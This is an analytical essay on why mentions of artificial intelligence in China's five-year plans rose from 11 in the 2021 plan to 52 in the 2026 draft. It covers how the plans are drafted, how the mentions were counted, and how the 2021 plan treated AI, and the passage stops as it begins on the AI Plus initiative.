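# The rise of AI from 11 to 52 mentions between China's 14th and 15th Five-Year Plans

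## What a five-year plan is and how its wording is decided

A five-year plan is the Chinese government's programme for the country's economy and society. The first dates from 1953, and the fifteenth covers 2026 to 2030. The government submitted the draft of the fifteenth plan to the national legislature on 5 March 2026. That day, the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that the draft mentions artificial intelligence (AI) 52 times, up from 11 in the fourteenth plan, of 2021. The Star, in Malaysia, also ran the article, under the title *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility*. The 2021 count is open to dispute. *China Bulletin* (2026), written by staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, gives some support to the new count. It reports over 50 mentions of AI, notably more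 than of any other technology.

Readers of Chinese policy have long counted words, because the Communist Party drafts its plans slowly and repeats its formulas on purpose. In *Same Strategy, But Different Emphasis*, the political scientist Minxin Pei (2025) counted the phrase "national security" in the Party documents behind the last three plans and found seven uses, then fifteen, then seventeen. Pei calls this a "crude measure". The count rose by only two between the last two documents, but a closer comparison turned up new tasks, such as protecting China's interests abroad and countering sanctions, and Pei concluded that the emphasis on security had grown. Readers also notice falling counts and first appearances. The Commission's staff found seven references to "reform and opening up" in the 2021 plan and one in its successor, while China Daily's *How China's five-year plans catalyze its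 rejuvenation* (2021) pointed out that "brain-like intelligence" had never before featured in a draft plan. The significance of any such mention depends on who put it there and who has to act on it.

### From Party recommendations to published plan

For decades, custom and scattered official documents governed how five-year plans were made. On 12 March 2026 the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, adopted the first law on the subject, at the same session that approved the 2026 plan. The law came too late to govern the drafting of that plan, but *NPC 2026* (2026), by NPC Observer, a website that follows the legislature, describes it as codifying the existing regime. Its articles are therefore a fair guide to how the 2026 plan was drafted.

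The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning ministry, starts work on a five-year plan two to three years ahead with a midterm review of the current one, and gathers suggestions from ministries and experts, according to Fortune (2021). Drafting of the 2021 plan began as early as 2018, according to Beijing Review.

The Party then takes over. Its Central Committee, which has about two hundred members, set out economic and social priorities in July 2024, and consultations for the 2026 plan ran from January to October 2025. According to Xi Jinping's own account, which Harris (2026) follows in *Plenums and Plans in China*, a working group under Xi sent six research teams to the provinces, 35 research projects took place in Beijing, and officials condensed more than a million comments into about 1,500 suggestions. Harris finds few if any radical proposals in the resulting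 texts, for instance on rural land ownership, and suspects that the consultations had narrow limits from the start.

This process produces the Party recommendations (建议), which the Central Committee adopted in October 2020 for the 2021 plan and on 23 October 2025 for the 2026 plan. They are much shorter than the plan itself. The 2020 recommendations ran to about 20,000 Chinese characters, a third of the length of the plan that followed. But they settle most of the plan's content, and Harris sees the 2026 plan as adding detail to the recommendations without leaving their main topics. For example, Pei found a single mention of AI in the science and technology section of the 2020 recommendations, and nearly a whole section on AI strategy in those of 2025. The Party had therefore decided to give AI more room by October 2025, before officials wrote the plan over the following winter.

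The State Council, China's cabinet, is responsible for turning the recommendations into a full draft, which the NDRC writes with other ministries. Wei (2026), in *Law on National Development Plans*, compares the three drafts of the new law with the final text. All of them require the planners to work from the Party's recommendations. The planners must also send their draft back to the Party leadership and the State Council before it goes to the legislature. The NPC's Financial and Economic Committee examines a preliminary version before the annual session. Officials also seek outside opinion again at this stage. For example, Premier Li Qiang chaired a symposium on the draft in Shandong province on 2 February 2026.

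In both 2021 and 2026, the NPC had the draft before it on 5 March. Delegations from the provinces and other constituencies review it in groups, the Financial and Economic Committee reports on their comments, and the full session votes. The legal scholar Jamie Horsley, writing alongside Czin and Pearson in *What to look out for at this year’s meeting of China’s legislature*, observes that the legislature has never voted down an item on the agenda of its annual session, but that deputies do make modest revisions to drafts. The reported figure of 52 comes from the 5 March draft, so the count may differ in the text that deputies approved a week later.

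The NPC approved the 2021 plan on 11 March 2021, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China’s 14th Five-Year Plan* (2021). It approved the 2026 plan on 12 March 2026, with 2,762 of its 2,878 deputies present, according to China Information News (2026). MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the new plan was published on 13 March. The published document is the complete plan, although its title, "outline" (纲要), misleads many foreign readers into thinking a longer version exists.

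After the national plan is adopted, the new law has the NDRC and other ministries draw up guidance on carrying it out, and the State Council break its main indicators down into yearly targets. National plans for particular fields and regions must be based on the five-year plan. Provinces write their own five-year plans, which also cover AI. They submit drafts to the NDRC for alignment with the national plan, then file the approved versions with it. Provincial legislatures hold their annual sessions before the national one in March, so in practice a province can start from the Party recommendations without waiting for the national plan. To change the national plan midway, the State Council has to propose the change, the Party leadership has to agree, and the NPC's Standing Committee has to approve it.

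### Body text, boxes and indicators

The draft of the 2026 plan has more than 70,000 characters in 18 parts and 62 chapters, according to Hunan Daily (2026). The 2021 plan had more than 63,000, so the draft is only about a tenth longer, which is far too little to explain the rise in AI mentions from 11 to 52.

Most of a plan is body text, divided into chapters and sections, which promises that the state will strengthen, accelerate or improve various things. Few of these promises include a number or a deadline. Boxes (专栏) set into the text list particular projects. For example, in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation of the final plan by an EU assistance project, Chapter 5 names embodied AI, meaning AI that controls robots and other physical machines, in a list of future sources of growth. Box 3 gives the specifics, including shared training environments,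 models that combine a "large brain" and a "small brain", and the commercialisation of humanoid robots. Chuncheng Evening News (2026) counted 109 major projects in six areas in the draft plan. The largest group, 28 projects, concerns industry, new technologies and research.

Some copies of a plan omit the boxes, so a search of those copies will miss every mention inside them. The body text refers to the boxes by number, which can help a reader notice that they are missing. For example, the passage on climate change in Hebei Daily's *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (2026), which prints the final text, ends with a reference to Box 20.

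Box 1 is the indicator table, and it is the closest thing in the plan to a scorecard. It has 20 numbered indicators, each with one of two labels. A binding target is a number that the government undertakes to meet, and it assigns responsibility for meeting it to particular regions and departments. An anticipatory target is a number that the government expects the market to reach, with official help. The 2026 plan has eight binding indicators and twelve anticipatory ones. A few of them show where the line falls:

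| Indicator in the 2026 plan | Latest figure | Target | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of research and development spending | 9.1% (2025) | Above 7% a year | Anticipatory |
| Core digital industries as a share of GDP | 10.5% (2024) | 12.5% by 2030 | Anticipatory |
| Average schooling of the working-age population | 11.3 years (2025) | 11.7 years by 2030 | Binding |
| Non-fossil share of energy consumption | 21.7% (2025) | 25% by 2030 | Binding |

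No indicator measures AI. The nearest is the share of core digital industries in GDP, which is anticipatory rather than binding and covers much besides AI. The binding indicators concern schooling, the environment, grain and energy, where the state provides the service itself or can order others to comply. Chapter 62 makes a similar distinction between tasks. Officials must break down and assign the binding work in public services, environmental protection and security, while for industrial development the only requirement is a favourable policy, institutional and legal environment. Most of what a plan can contain about AI as an industry falls under this looser requirement, regardless of how often the plan mentions AI.

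### What a phrase in the plan does

China's first five-year plan, in 1953, followed the Soviet model, in which planners set detailed quantities for the state to produce and favoured heavy industry, partly at the expense of agriculture. This model began to weaken after 1979, as market reforms created a mix of public and private owners whose output ministries could not dictate item by item. By the 2000s, Harris writes, the plans had largely replaced detailed growth targets with broad policy frameworks, along with provisions for certain specific projects. In 2003 the old planning commission, originally a copy of the Soviet planning agency Gosplan, became the NDRC. In 2006 the government changed the word for "plan" in the title from *jihua* (计划) to *guihua* (规划), which has more the sense of strategic guidance.

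The 2026 plan gives the market the "decisive role in resource allocation". It calls for keeping economic growth "within a reasonable range" and setting a target each year, rather than fixing a rate for all five years. A plan of this kind works mainly by showing what the leadership will favour to people across a very large state and in the businesses that deal with it.

The phrase gives officials a justification for acting and an obligation to act. The new law requires every region and department to make policies that conform to the plan's directions for industry, and it makes progress on the plan an important reference for judging how well they have done their duty. Chapter 61 adds that they must account for that progress in their work reports to the Party's Central Committee. A city official who wants to spend money on AI in hospitals can cite the plan, and one who has done nothing about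 a field that the plan names repeatedly has to explain why.

The plan's wording also affects spending and lending, though less automatically. Central government funds must go first to the major tasks, policies and projects that the plan identifies. The instruction for banks is softer. Financial policy is to "actively support" the plan's key areas, and Chapter 4 calls for more medium- and long-term lending for digital and intelligent upgrades in manufacturing. A bank manager can read this as a sign of which loans have political backing, but it does not order the bank to lend to a given borrower, and the borrower may still fail.

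How much a firm benefits depends heavily on where the phrase appears. Chapter 62 promises faster approval and priority for land, use of the sea and funding to the major projects that the plan identifies. A general sentence in the body text doesn't automatically bring these benefits, but a firm can infer from it where provincial plans and public money are likely to go next. The drafters of the planning law seem to have wanted the plan to guide more than businesses. Wei's comparison shows that early versions of the law described the plan as guiding the conduct of "business entities" (经营主体), while the final version has "social actors" (社会主体), a wider term that also appears in the opening paragraph of the 2026 plan.

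Every step in this chain leaves some leeway. The Commission's staff note that local governments have traditionally had some room to fit central guidance to their own priorities. The new law may not reduce this leeway much. China Policy's *Two Sessions* finds the link between planning and budgeting underdeveloped, and the rules on accountability for unauthorised changes too vague to be effective. Repeating a goal does not guarantee results either. The Party has repeatedly pledged to raise household consumption, but given its poor record, Pei expects the latest measures to have a marginal effect at most.

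## How the mentions were counted and whether the count holds

The figures of 52 and 11 come from the South China Morning Post's article. The version in The Star does not explain how the reporters counted, including whether they searched in Chinese or English and whether they included headings and boxes. A second pair of figures appeared later that month in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a Stanford collection of expert comments on technology in the new plan. In it, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics also reports 52 mentions in the new plan, but only six in the 2021 plan. Chorzempa does not explain the counting method either. Mentions of AI rose almost fivefold by the Post's figures and almost ninefold by Chorzempa's.

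Anyone with the Chinese texts can check these numbers by searching for 人工智能, the official term for artificial intelligence. The four characters never change form, and the 2026 draft does not use the Latin letters "AI" anywhere.

### The 2026 draft: 52 mentions

The simplest rule is to count every occurrence of 人工智能, including those in headings and boxes. This gives exactly 52 mentions in the draft that the Chinese government submitted to the legislature, with 30 in the body text and 22 in the boxes.

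| Part of the 2026 draft | Body text | Boxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three: science and technology | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Four: Digital China | 23 | 17 | 40 |
| Five: domestic market | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Seven: opening to the world | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Eleven: population, education and health | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Twelve: living standards and jobs | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The other twelve parts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole draft | 30 | 22 | 52 |

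The Post's figure for 2026 is therefore correct, provided that the boxes and headings count.

The mentions are concentrated in Part Four, which fills six of the draft's 135 pages and has 40 of the 52 mentions, or 77%. The other 129 pages have twelve, about one every eleven pages. In Part Four's body text, the opening paragraph has one mention, Chapter 12 (computing power, algorithms and data) has five, Chapter 13 (applications) has nine, and Chapter 14 (rules and international cooperation) has eight. Part Four's other 17 mentions, a third of the draft's total, are in Box 10, a one-page list of projects under AI Plus, the national policy of applying AI across the economy and government.

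Parts of the plan with a zero in the table can still concern AI. Part Two, on industry, never uses the term 人工智能, but it uses the shorter word 智能 ("intelligent" or "smart") about twenty times, in phrases such as "intelligent manufacturing", "intelligent driving" and "embodied intelligence". Part Fifteen, on defence, also lacks the full term but calls for faster development of unmanned intelligent combat forces. No part, chapter or section title contains the full term. The title of Part Four instead uses 数智 ("digital-intelligent"), a compound that occurs about 25 times in the draft.

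Two technical problems can make a recount come out too low. In the draft's PDF, a line break in Chapter 14 splits one mention in two, so a plain search of the extracted text finds 51 instead of 52. The undercount is larger in copies of the final plan that show the boxes as images, such as one from Xinhua, the state news agency, because a search can find only the 30 or so mentions in the body text.

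The legislature's revisions don't seem to have changed the count. Through Chapter 20, the body of the final text has the same 26 mentions as the draft, in the same places. The changes in those chapters are small and concern other matters, such as adding geothermal energy to a passage on power generation and adding the low-altitude economy (drones and other low-flying aircraft) to a list of fields that need new laws. The total for the approved plan could still differ from 52 if revisions added or removed mentions in the later chapters or the boxes, but probably not by much.

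### The 2021 plan: eleven or six

The boxes probably also explain the disagreement about the 2021 plan. The Chinese government's *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十四个五年规划和2035年远景目标纲要* (2021), the complete Chinese text of the plan, includes the boxes as ordinary text. A copy on the website of China's Ministry of Transport has blank space in their place.

In the first 19 of the plan's 65 chapters, the body text mentions AI five times: twice in Chapter 4, twice in Chapter 15 and once in Chapter 18. A search of a copy without boxes would therefore match Chorzempa's count of six if the remaining 46 chapters contained exactly one more mention. The boxes add to the count. For example, the first entry in Box 2, on frontier research, is headed "new-generation artificial intelligence".

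The most likely explanation is that Chorzempa counted six mentions in the body text alone, while the Post counted eleven by including the boxes. If so, the 2021 plan has exactly one more body mention after Chapter 19 and five mentions in its boxes, including the heading in Box 2. Searching the later chapters and boxes would test this inference. Chorzempa may have reached six in another way, such as by searching an English translation. The proportions look plausible, since boxes would contain five of the eleven mentions in 2021, or 45%, compared with 42% in the 2026 draft.

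If the explanation is right, the ninefold rise in Chorzempa's comparison comes from setting a 2026 total that includes boxes against a 2021 total that leaves them out. Mentions rose from 11 to 52 (a factor of 4.7) if boxes are counted in both plans, or from 6 to 30 (a factor of 5) if they are left out of both.

### How much the ratio depends on the rule

Other choices also affect the result. The table below compares the recount of the 2026 draft with the published figures of 11 and 6 for the 2021 plan, which are assumed to be correct.

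| Counting rule | 2021 | 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All text, including headings and boxes | 11 | 52 | 4.7 |
| Body text only | 6 | 30 | 5.0 |
| Boxes in 2026 but not in 2021 | 6 | 52 | 8.7 |
| All text except headings | 10 at most | 44 | 4.4 at least |
| All text except the slogan "AI Plus" | 11 | 43 | 3.9 |
| All text except Box 10 of the 2026 draft | 11 | 35 | 3.2 |
| Mentions per 10,000 characters | 1.7 | 7.4 | 4.3 |

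The slogan "AI Plus" (人工智能+) occurs nine times in the draft. Seven of these are in Box 10, in the title and the headings of all six entries. The government first announced the policy in 2024, so the 2021 plan could not have used the name. Someone who regards the repeated headings as padding can reasonably leave the slogan out of the count, which lowers the ratio to 3.9.

Leaving out all of Box 10 is stricter and harder to justify, because besides its headings the box contains ten mentions in descriptions of actual projects, and earlier plans also used boxes to list projects. The resulting ratio of 3.2 is best seen as a lower limit.

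Adjusting for the plans' lengths changes the increase only slightly. Based on Hunan Daily's character totals for the two plans, mentions rose from about 1.7 to 7.4 per 10,000 characters, a factor of 4.3.

Counting two related terms would raise the 2026 figure from 52 to 59. The draft uses 具身智能 ("embodied intelligence", or embodied AI) five times and 智能体 ("agents", meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) twice. The count of 52 excludes them because neither contains the full term 人工智能. Neither appears in the first nineteen chapters of the 2021 plan's body text.

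Counts in English can also go wrong here. In the DigiChina forum, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang translates the same Chinese words as "embodied AI" that Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute translates as "embodied intelligence". A translation that follows Zhang's usage would add five hits to an English search for "AI" without any change in the original. Searches in Chinese can produce false matches too. A search for 智能体 ("agent") also finds the draft's "AI experience centres" (人工智能体验中心), because the last two characters of "artificial intelligence" and the first character of "experience" form the same three-character string.

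Searching for 智能 alone is too broad. It finds roughly twice as many occurrences as the full term, including references to smart grids, smart homes and numerical control systems for machine tools. Some of these products may use modern AI, but the text rarely makes clear which. The full term is a better measure because a reader can be fairly sure what each occurrence refers to, even though it misses some relevant passages.

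The number of mentions at least tripled under every counting rule, and it rose four- to fivefold under the most natural ones. The Post's comparison is a fair summary if its figure for 2021 is right.

### What happened to the neighbouring words

The rise in mentions of AI means more if mentions of similar terms did not rise too. Otherwise, the draft might simply cover technology of every kind more, rather than AI in particular.

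Quantum technology is a useful comparison because both plans treat it as a frontier field alongside AI. The word for "quantum" (量子) occurs seven times, counting the boxes, in both the science and innovation part of the 2021 plan and the corresponding part of the 2026 draft. Mentions of AI in the same parts rose from three to five. The whole increase is in the boxes, as the body text of these parts mentions AI twice in each plan.

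Nearly all of the identifiable increase is in the new plan's part on digital development. The chapters on research, where the 2021 plan introduced AI as a scientific priority, mention it hardly more often than they did in the old plan. The 2026 draft as a whole mentions "quantum" ten times and AI 52 times, so the growth in attention to AI was not part of a general growth in attention to frontier technologies.

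Part Five of the 2021 plan and Part Four of the 2026 draft are both about building a "Digital China", so they suit a closer comparison. The figures below cover their body text and headings but not the boxes.

| Term | 2021 plan, Part Five | 2026 draft, Part Four |
|---|---|---|
| 人工智能 (artificial intelligence) | 3 | 23 |
| 数字 (digital) | 55 | 8 |
| 数智 (digital-intelligent) | 0 | 16 |
| 数据 (data) | 38 | 46 |
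| 安全 (safety or security) | 28 | 11 |

The fall in "digital" is much larger than the rise in AI. In 2021 the drafters used the word widely, as in digital economy, digital society, digital government, digital villages and digital families. By 2026 they had largely stopped. The first three terms in the table together occur 58 times in the 2021 part and 47 times in the 2026 part, but the later part is about a sixth shorter, so their combined frequency is about the same.

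Much of the new vocabulary therefore replaced old vocabulary in similar places. A section of the 2021 plan promises a better "digital life", and one in the 2026 draft promises a better "digital-intelligent life". The 2021 plan would use digital technology to improve early warning and emergency response, and the 2026 draft would use AI for a similar purpose. Some of these changes may be little more than new labels for existing programmes, while others may reflect a change in the technology that officials expect to use, since the systems available in 2026 could do things that those of 2021 could not. The counts don't distinguish between the two, so a reader has to compare the passages.

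Either way, given the substitution, the rise from 11 to 52 is good evidence that the drafters now choose AI as the name for what they want from digital technology, but much weaker evidence that they want several times more digital technology than before.

Mentions of "data" rose only from 38 to 46, though in a shorter text, while mentions of "digital" fell by more than half. Both plans treat data as a resource that needs rules on ownership, trading and sharing, and the drafters had no newer word for it.

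Most of the apparent decline in mentions of 安全, which means both "safety" and "security", comes from moving cybersecurity out of the plan's digital part. The 2021 plan has a cybersecurity section there, in which the word occurs 13 times. The 2026 draft moves the subject to Chapter 52, under national economic security, in a section where the word occurs ten times. The lower count in the digital part is therefore not good evidence that the government lost interest in digital safety and security. Because the word has both meanings, even an accurate total would combine mentions of an AI system's reliability with mentions of defending a computer network.

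Small edits can also change these totals. Between the draft and the final text, "mobile payments" in Chapter 14 became "digital payments", which raises the count for "digital" in Part Four from eight to nine. That edit doesn't affect a comparison with 55, but a few like it would matter a good deal when comparing six with eleven.

### What a count can and cannot measure

A count takes minutes, can be repeated by other people, and helps readers find the relevant passages, which in this case are on six pages of a 135-page document. Sorting the mentions as well as adding them up can also show a change in how the drafters use a term.

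The mentions can be sorted by whether AI appears as one item in a list of fields. In the first nineteen chapters of the 2021 plan, four of the five body mentions list AI with fields such as quantum information, sensors or blockchain. In the body of the 2026 draft, only six of the 30 mentions are in such lists. Most of the others are about developing, applying or regulating AI itself. Chorzempa describes AI as moving from "a sideshow listed among other critical technologies" to a key part of the government's ambitions. The sorted mentions support the first half of that description better than the totals alone do, although the 2021 sample is very small.

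The most obvious weakness of a count is that it gives every occurrence the same weight. The draft's one reference to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the broad abilities of a human, counts for as much as its one reference to AI phones. The writer Johanna Costigan argues in the DigiChina forum that official signals on AGI are revealing both because they are rare and because they exist at all. The total of 52 doesn't reflect this. The count also leaves out a related goal in Box 8, a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", because the phrase lacks the word "artificial".

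Where a plan mentions an industry can matter more than how often. According to Ben Murphy, a translation manager at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the 2021 plan mentioned commercial spaceflight only once, in passing. The 2026 draft mentions it three times, but one of these is the heading of its own entry in Box 3, which makes it one of ten new industries the state intends to develop. The increase is small in a word count, but the entry is an important change for a rocket company because the plan promises priority to its listed projects.

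A plan can also mention a topic often because the country is struggling with it. Murphy's main example is the role of companies in innovation. The 2021 plan called once for strengthening that role, and the 2026 plan devotes a whole chapter to it. Murphy reads this as a tacit admission that the problem remains unsolved and is getting worse. The higher count for AI may likewise reflect weaknesses that worry the leadership as well as strengths it wants to build on. For instance, the draft calls for high-performance AI chips while American export controls limit China's access to the best foreign ones.

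The total also combines mentions whose aims can conflict. Eight of the 52 are in Chapter 14, and many of those concern laws, risk management and the ownership of AI-generated material. Two more, in Part Twelve, concern the effects of AI on employment. An official may conclude from these passages that a project needs more caution, but from Chapter 13 that it needs more speed.

Timing also limits the comparison. The 2026 plan is the first since generative AI became popular, as DigiChina's editors point out, and governments in many countries said more about AI in 2026 than in 2021. The steady count for quantum technology suggests that the increase reflects something specific to AI, but it doesn't show that the increase was specific to China. Testing that would require counting the same term in comparable documents from other governments in both years, and few countries publish anything much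 like a five-year plan.

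## What the 2021 plan said about AI

AI appears eleven times in the Chinese government's complete Chinese text of the 2021 plan, six times in the body and five in the boxes, which confirms both published figures. No part, chapter or section title contains the term.

| Place in the 2021 plan | Role of AI | Listed with |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter 4, on laboratories | One of six fields for national laboratories | Quantum information, photonics and microelectronics, network communications, biomedicine, energy systems |
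| Chapter 4, on research projects | First of eight frontier fields | Quantum information, chips, health, brain science, crop and animal breeding, aerospace, deep earth and deep sea |
| Box 2 | First of seven frontier research programmes | Much the same fields as in the row above |
| Chapter 15, on key technologies | "Key algorithms", third of four fields | High-end chips, operating systems, sensors |
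| Chapter 15, on digital industries | First of five emerging industries | Big data, blockchain, cloud computing, cybersecurity |
| Box 8 (three mentions) | Sixth of seven digital industries | Cloud computing, big data, the internet of things, the industrial internet, blockchain, virtual reality |
| Chapter 18 | A kind of security technology | No list |
| Box 16 | One of four subjects for training centres | Chips, the industrial internet, energy storage |
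| Chapter 57 | Sixth of seven fields for civil-military coordination | The sea, aerospace, cyberspace, biology, new energy, quantum technology |

In eight of the eleven mentions, AI is one item in a list. The exceptions are the mention in Chapter 18 and two in Box 8's short entry on AI. AI comes first in three of the lists, so it was probably considered important, but the 14th Five-Year Plan hardly ever has a sentence about AI alone.

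### A frontier science

Chapter 4 is about the state's own research capacity. In the first section, the state promises to set up new national laboratories and reorganise the existing state key laboratories, with AI among the fields they should concentrate on. In the second, it promises large national research projects in areas that matter for national security and overall development, with AI listed first.

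The next sentence of Chapter 4 has a different list, of technologies on which the state should concentrate its best resources to meet the country's urgent and long-term needs. It covers the control of infectious diseases, medical equipment, key components, basic materials, and oil and gas exploration, but not AI. In early 2021, a year into the pandemic and with American restrictions on technology exports tightening, the plan seems to have treated AI as a science with great promise rather than as something the country was already short of.

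Box 2 gives more detail. Its entry on "new-generation artificial intelligence" has four tasks:

- breakthroughs in basic theory;
- the development of specialised chips;
- the construction of open-source algorithm platforms, such as deep learning frameworks (the software libraries with which engineers build and train neural networks);
- innovation in learning, reasoning and decision-making, and in the processing of images, speech, video and natural language.

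The AI entry has no deadline or performance target. The quantum information entry just below it is more concrete, listing machines for researchers to build, including a prototype general-purpose quantum computer and a practical quantum simulator. The last entry in the box is more specific still, listing individual missions such as the fourth phase of the lunar exploration programme. An official could have checked in 2025 whether the lunar programme was on course, but would have had trouble deciding whether "innovation" in speech processing had taken place.

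The chips and the frameworks are the most specific items in the AI entry, and AI developers need both before they can build anything else. Chapter 15 supports the aim for frameworks with a broader policy on open-source software. It promises to help open-source communities and improve legal protection for their work, and it encourages companies to publish source code and hardware designs.

### One digital industry among seven

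From Chapter 15 onwards, the Chinese government's *Outline of the 14th Five-Year Plan (2021-2025)* presents AI as a branch of the digital economy. The chapter is called "Pole Position in the Digital Economy" in the English version on the Fujian provincial government's website. Its first section lists "key artificial intelligence algorithms" among the digital technologies that need faster research and repeated testing in use. Its second section lists AI first among the "emerging digital industries" that the state wants to grow.

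Box 8 describes what the state wants from seven such industries. The AI entry is a single sentence of fewer than 80 Chinese characters, about as long as the entry on blockchain. It has four aims. The first is to build AI datasets for key industries, and the second is to develop settings for training and running algorithms. The third concerns smart medical equipment, smart vehicles and smart recognition systems. The fourth is to create open AI platforms, both general and industry-specific, on which other organisations can build applications.

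This entry is much closer than Box 2 to a policy for using AI. It includes datasets and industry platforms that a hospital or a carmaker would need, but that would be of little interest to a theorist. The products it lists, however, are all devices or systems that a manufacturer could sell. Nothing in the entry is about AI changing how a whole industry works, and like Box 2, it contains no numbers.

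The AI entry doesn't mention regulation either, although the blockchain entry ends with a promise to improve it. The drafters apparently saw more need to supervise blockchain, which they wanted to use in finance, than AI.

Nearly all of the government's specific goals for AI are in these two boxes. The rest of the plan presents AI as a priority but does not specify that this meant chips, frameworks, datasets and platforms.

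### Security, training and the military

The mention in Chapter 18 is the hardest to interpret. It appears in a section on cybersecurity, between promises to do more research on key cybersecurity technologies and to make the cybersecurity industry more competitive. The Chinese phrase, 人工智能安全技术, could mean technology that makes AI systems safe or secure, or AI technology that protects networks. The English version uses the second meaning, "technological innovation in artificial intelligence for security". The surrounding text fits that reading better, but doesn't rule out the other. If the translation is right, none of the 2021 plan's mentions of AI concern the risks of AI itself.

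Box 16, on education, promises platforms that bring universities and companies together in AI and three other fields, and joint bases for training graduate students. It does not give the number of people to train.

Chapter 57, on coordinating military and civilian development, lists AI among seven fields in which the armed forces and civilian institutions should share research facilities and adapt each other's results. This is the only mention of AI outside science, the digital economy and education. Chapter 56, on modernising the armed forces, calls for faster development of "intelligent" weapons but does not use the full term for AI.

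### Uses of AI under other names

The 2021 plan proposes many more uses of AI than its eleven mentions of the term suggest, because it usually calls them "digital" or "smart". The clearest case is Box 9, which lists ten areas of application for digital technology, from transport to government services, without mentioning AI. Its examples include self-driving vehicles, software that helps doctors read medical images and make diagnoses, smart speakers, and service robots for the home. By 2021 most engineers would have called at least the first two AI.

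The same is true of several chapters. Chapter 17 calls for officials to use digital technology to support their decisions, and frequently updated big data for monitoring and forecasting. Chapter 55 includes plans for an "intelligent" big-data platform for the police. Chapter 54, on workplace safety, calls for robots to take over dangerous jobs, but the chapter on employment doesn't mention AI replacing workers.

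The plan also discusses rules for these uses without calling them AI. Chapter 18 proposes to explore regulatory frameworks for driverless vehicles, online medical services, financial technology and smart delivery, and to improve the laws and ethical review that apply to them. At least two of the four depend heavily on AI. The government was therefore already considering how to regulate some AI products in 2021, but it treated each application separately and did not propose rules for AI in general.

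Translation can easily hide this choice of words. In Chapter 15, the government wanted companies to join a campaign called 上云用数赋智, roughly "move to the cloud, use data, add intelligence", which the English version translates as "cloud-based big data and AI initiatives". Someone searching the English version for "AI" would conclude that the plan named AI as a tool for upgrading traditional industries, but the Chinese phrase has only the character for "intelligence" (智).

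### Digital transformation as the goal for the whole economy

The 2021 plan is more ambitious about digital technology than about AI. Part Five opens with a promise to build a digital economy, a digital society and a digital government, and, in the English version, to "transform the pattern of production, lifestyle, and governance models through digital transformation". The Chinese is a little stronger, with digital transformation *driving* these changes and the added word 整体, meaning "as a whole" or "across the board". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translates the title of Part Five as "Accelerate digitalization-based development and construct a digital China" in its version of the plan, *Outline of the People's Republic of China 14th Five-Year Plan* (2021).

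Chapter 15 would combine digital technology with the "real economy", meaning the production of goods and services as opposed to finance, to upgrade old industries and create new ones. It covers research, design, manufacturing, management and sales, as well as services and farming. Chapter 16 would likewise bring digital technology to schools, hospitals, care homes, cities and villages, and Chapter 17 would bring it to the state. Chapters 16 and 17 do not mention AI.

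The indicator table in Box 1 reflects this order of priorities. It includes the core industries of the digital economy, which the Chinese government expected to grow from 7.8% of GDP in 2020 to 10% in 2025, but it has no indicator for AI, and neither does the 2026 plan. In Chapter 18, the government also promised better statistics on the digital economy.

The plan also treats computing power, which AI developers need in large amounts, as digital infrastructure. Chapter 11 promises a national system of big-data centres, better allocation of computing power between them, and supercomputers capable of a billion billion calculations per second, or ten times that. It does not connect any of this with training AI models.

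The plan's slogans show the same preference. Three chapters use "Internet +" slogans, which are "Internet + public services", "Internet + government services" and "Internet + regulation". In 2021, the internet was still the technology that officials expected to add to other fields.

### Why AI had so little room

China already had much larger ambitions for AI by then. In July 2017 the State Council issued the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which set goals for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The 2017 plan also called for a core AI industry worth more than 400 billion yuan by 2025 and 1 trillion yuan by 2030.

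One of its goals for 2025 was for AI to become the main force behind industrial upgrading and economic transformation. The 2021 plan, which covered the five years to 2025, gave this role to digital transformation instead. It also left out the industry targets and the goal of world leadership in AI. The 2021 plan kept the name "new-generation artificial intelligence" only as the heading of an entry in Box 2.

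The 2021 plan doesn't explain the difference, so any answer is an inference. The simplest is that the drafters saw no need to repeat a policy that already ran to 2030. Chapter 64 leaves detailed timetables in fields such as innovation and the digital economy to separate national plans. This probably explains why the 2021 plan has no AI targets. It is a less convincing explanation for the low number of mentions, since the 2026 plan also followed a detailed national AI policy and mentions AI 52 times.

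The limits of the technology must have mattered too. When officials were drafting the plan in 2020, most AI products did one narrow job, such as recognising faces or transcribing speech, and the tasks and products in Boxes 2 and 8 are mostly of this kind. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, twenty months after the legislature approved the plan. A planner in 2020 could reasonably think of AI as one component of a digital system, alongside sensors, databases and cloud services. But AI was even less capable in 2017, when the State Council expected it to transform the economy, so these limits cannot be the whole explanation either.

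Digitalization was also a more practical goal than AI for an entire country. A village office that had no use for AI could still put its records online. The pandemic had just made remote services urgent, and Chapter 16 promotes online classrooms and internet hospitals. Officials could roughly measure the digital economy as a share of GDP, but to do the same for AI they would have had to decide how much of a phone or a car counted as AI.

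The plan contains only weak evidence that the government played down AI to avoid alarming other countries. The motive is conceivable, since Chinese officials had largely stopped talking about Made in China 2025, an industrial policy from 2015, after the United States strongly criticized it. But drafters who wanted to play down AI would be unlikely to put it at the top of the list of frontier sciences or name it in a chapter on cooperation with the military.

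The most plausible explanation is that the drafters treated AI as part of the "digital" category. They considered it an important research subject and included many of its uses, but did not yet see it as a separate force in the economy.

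## How AI Plus entered Chinese policy between the two plans

Three years after the 2021 plan, the Chinese government named the idea of adding AI to every part of the economy "AI Plus". On 5 March 2024, Premier Li Qiang promised to "launch an AI Plus initiative" in the government work report, the speech in which the premier tells the NPC each March what the government intends to do that year. The quotation comes from the official English version in the Fujian government's *New Initiatives*.

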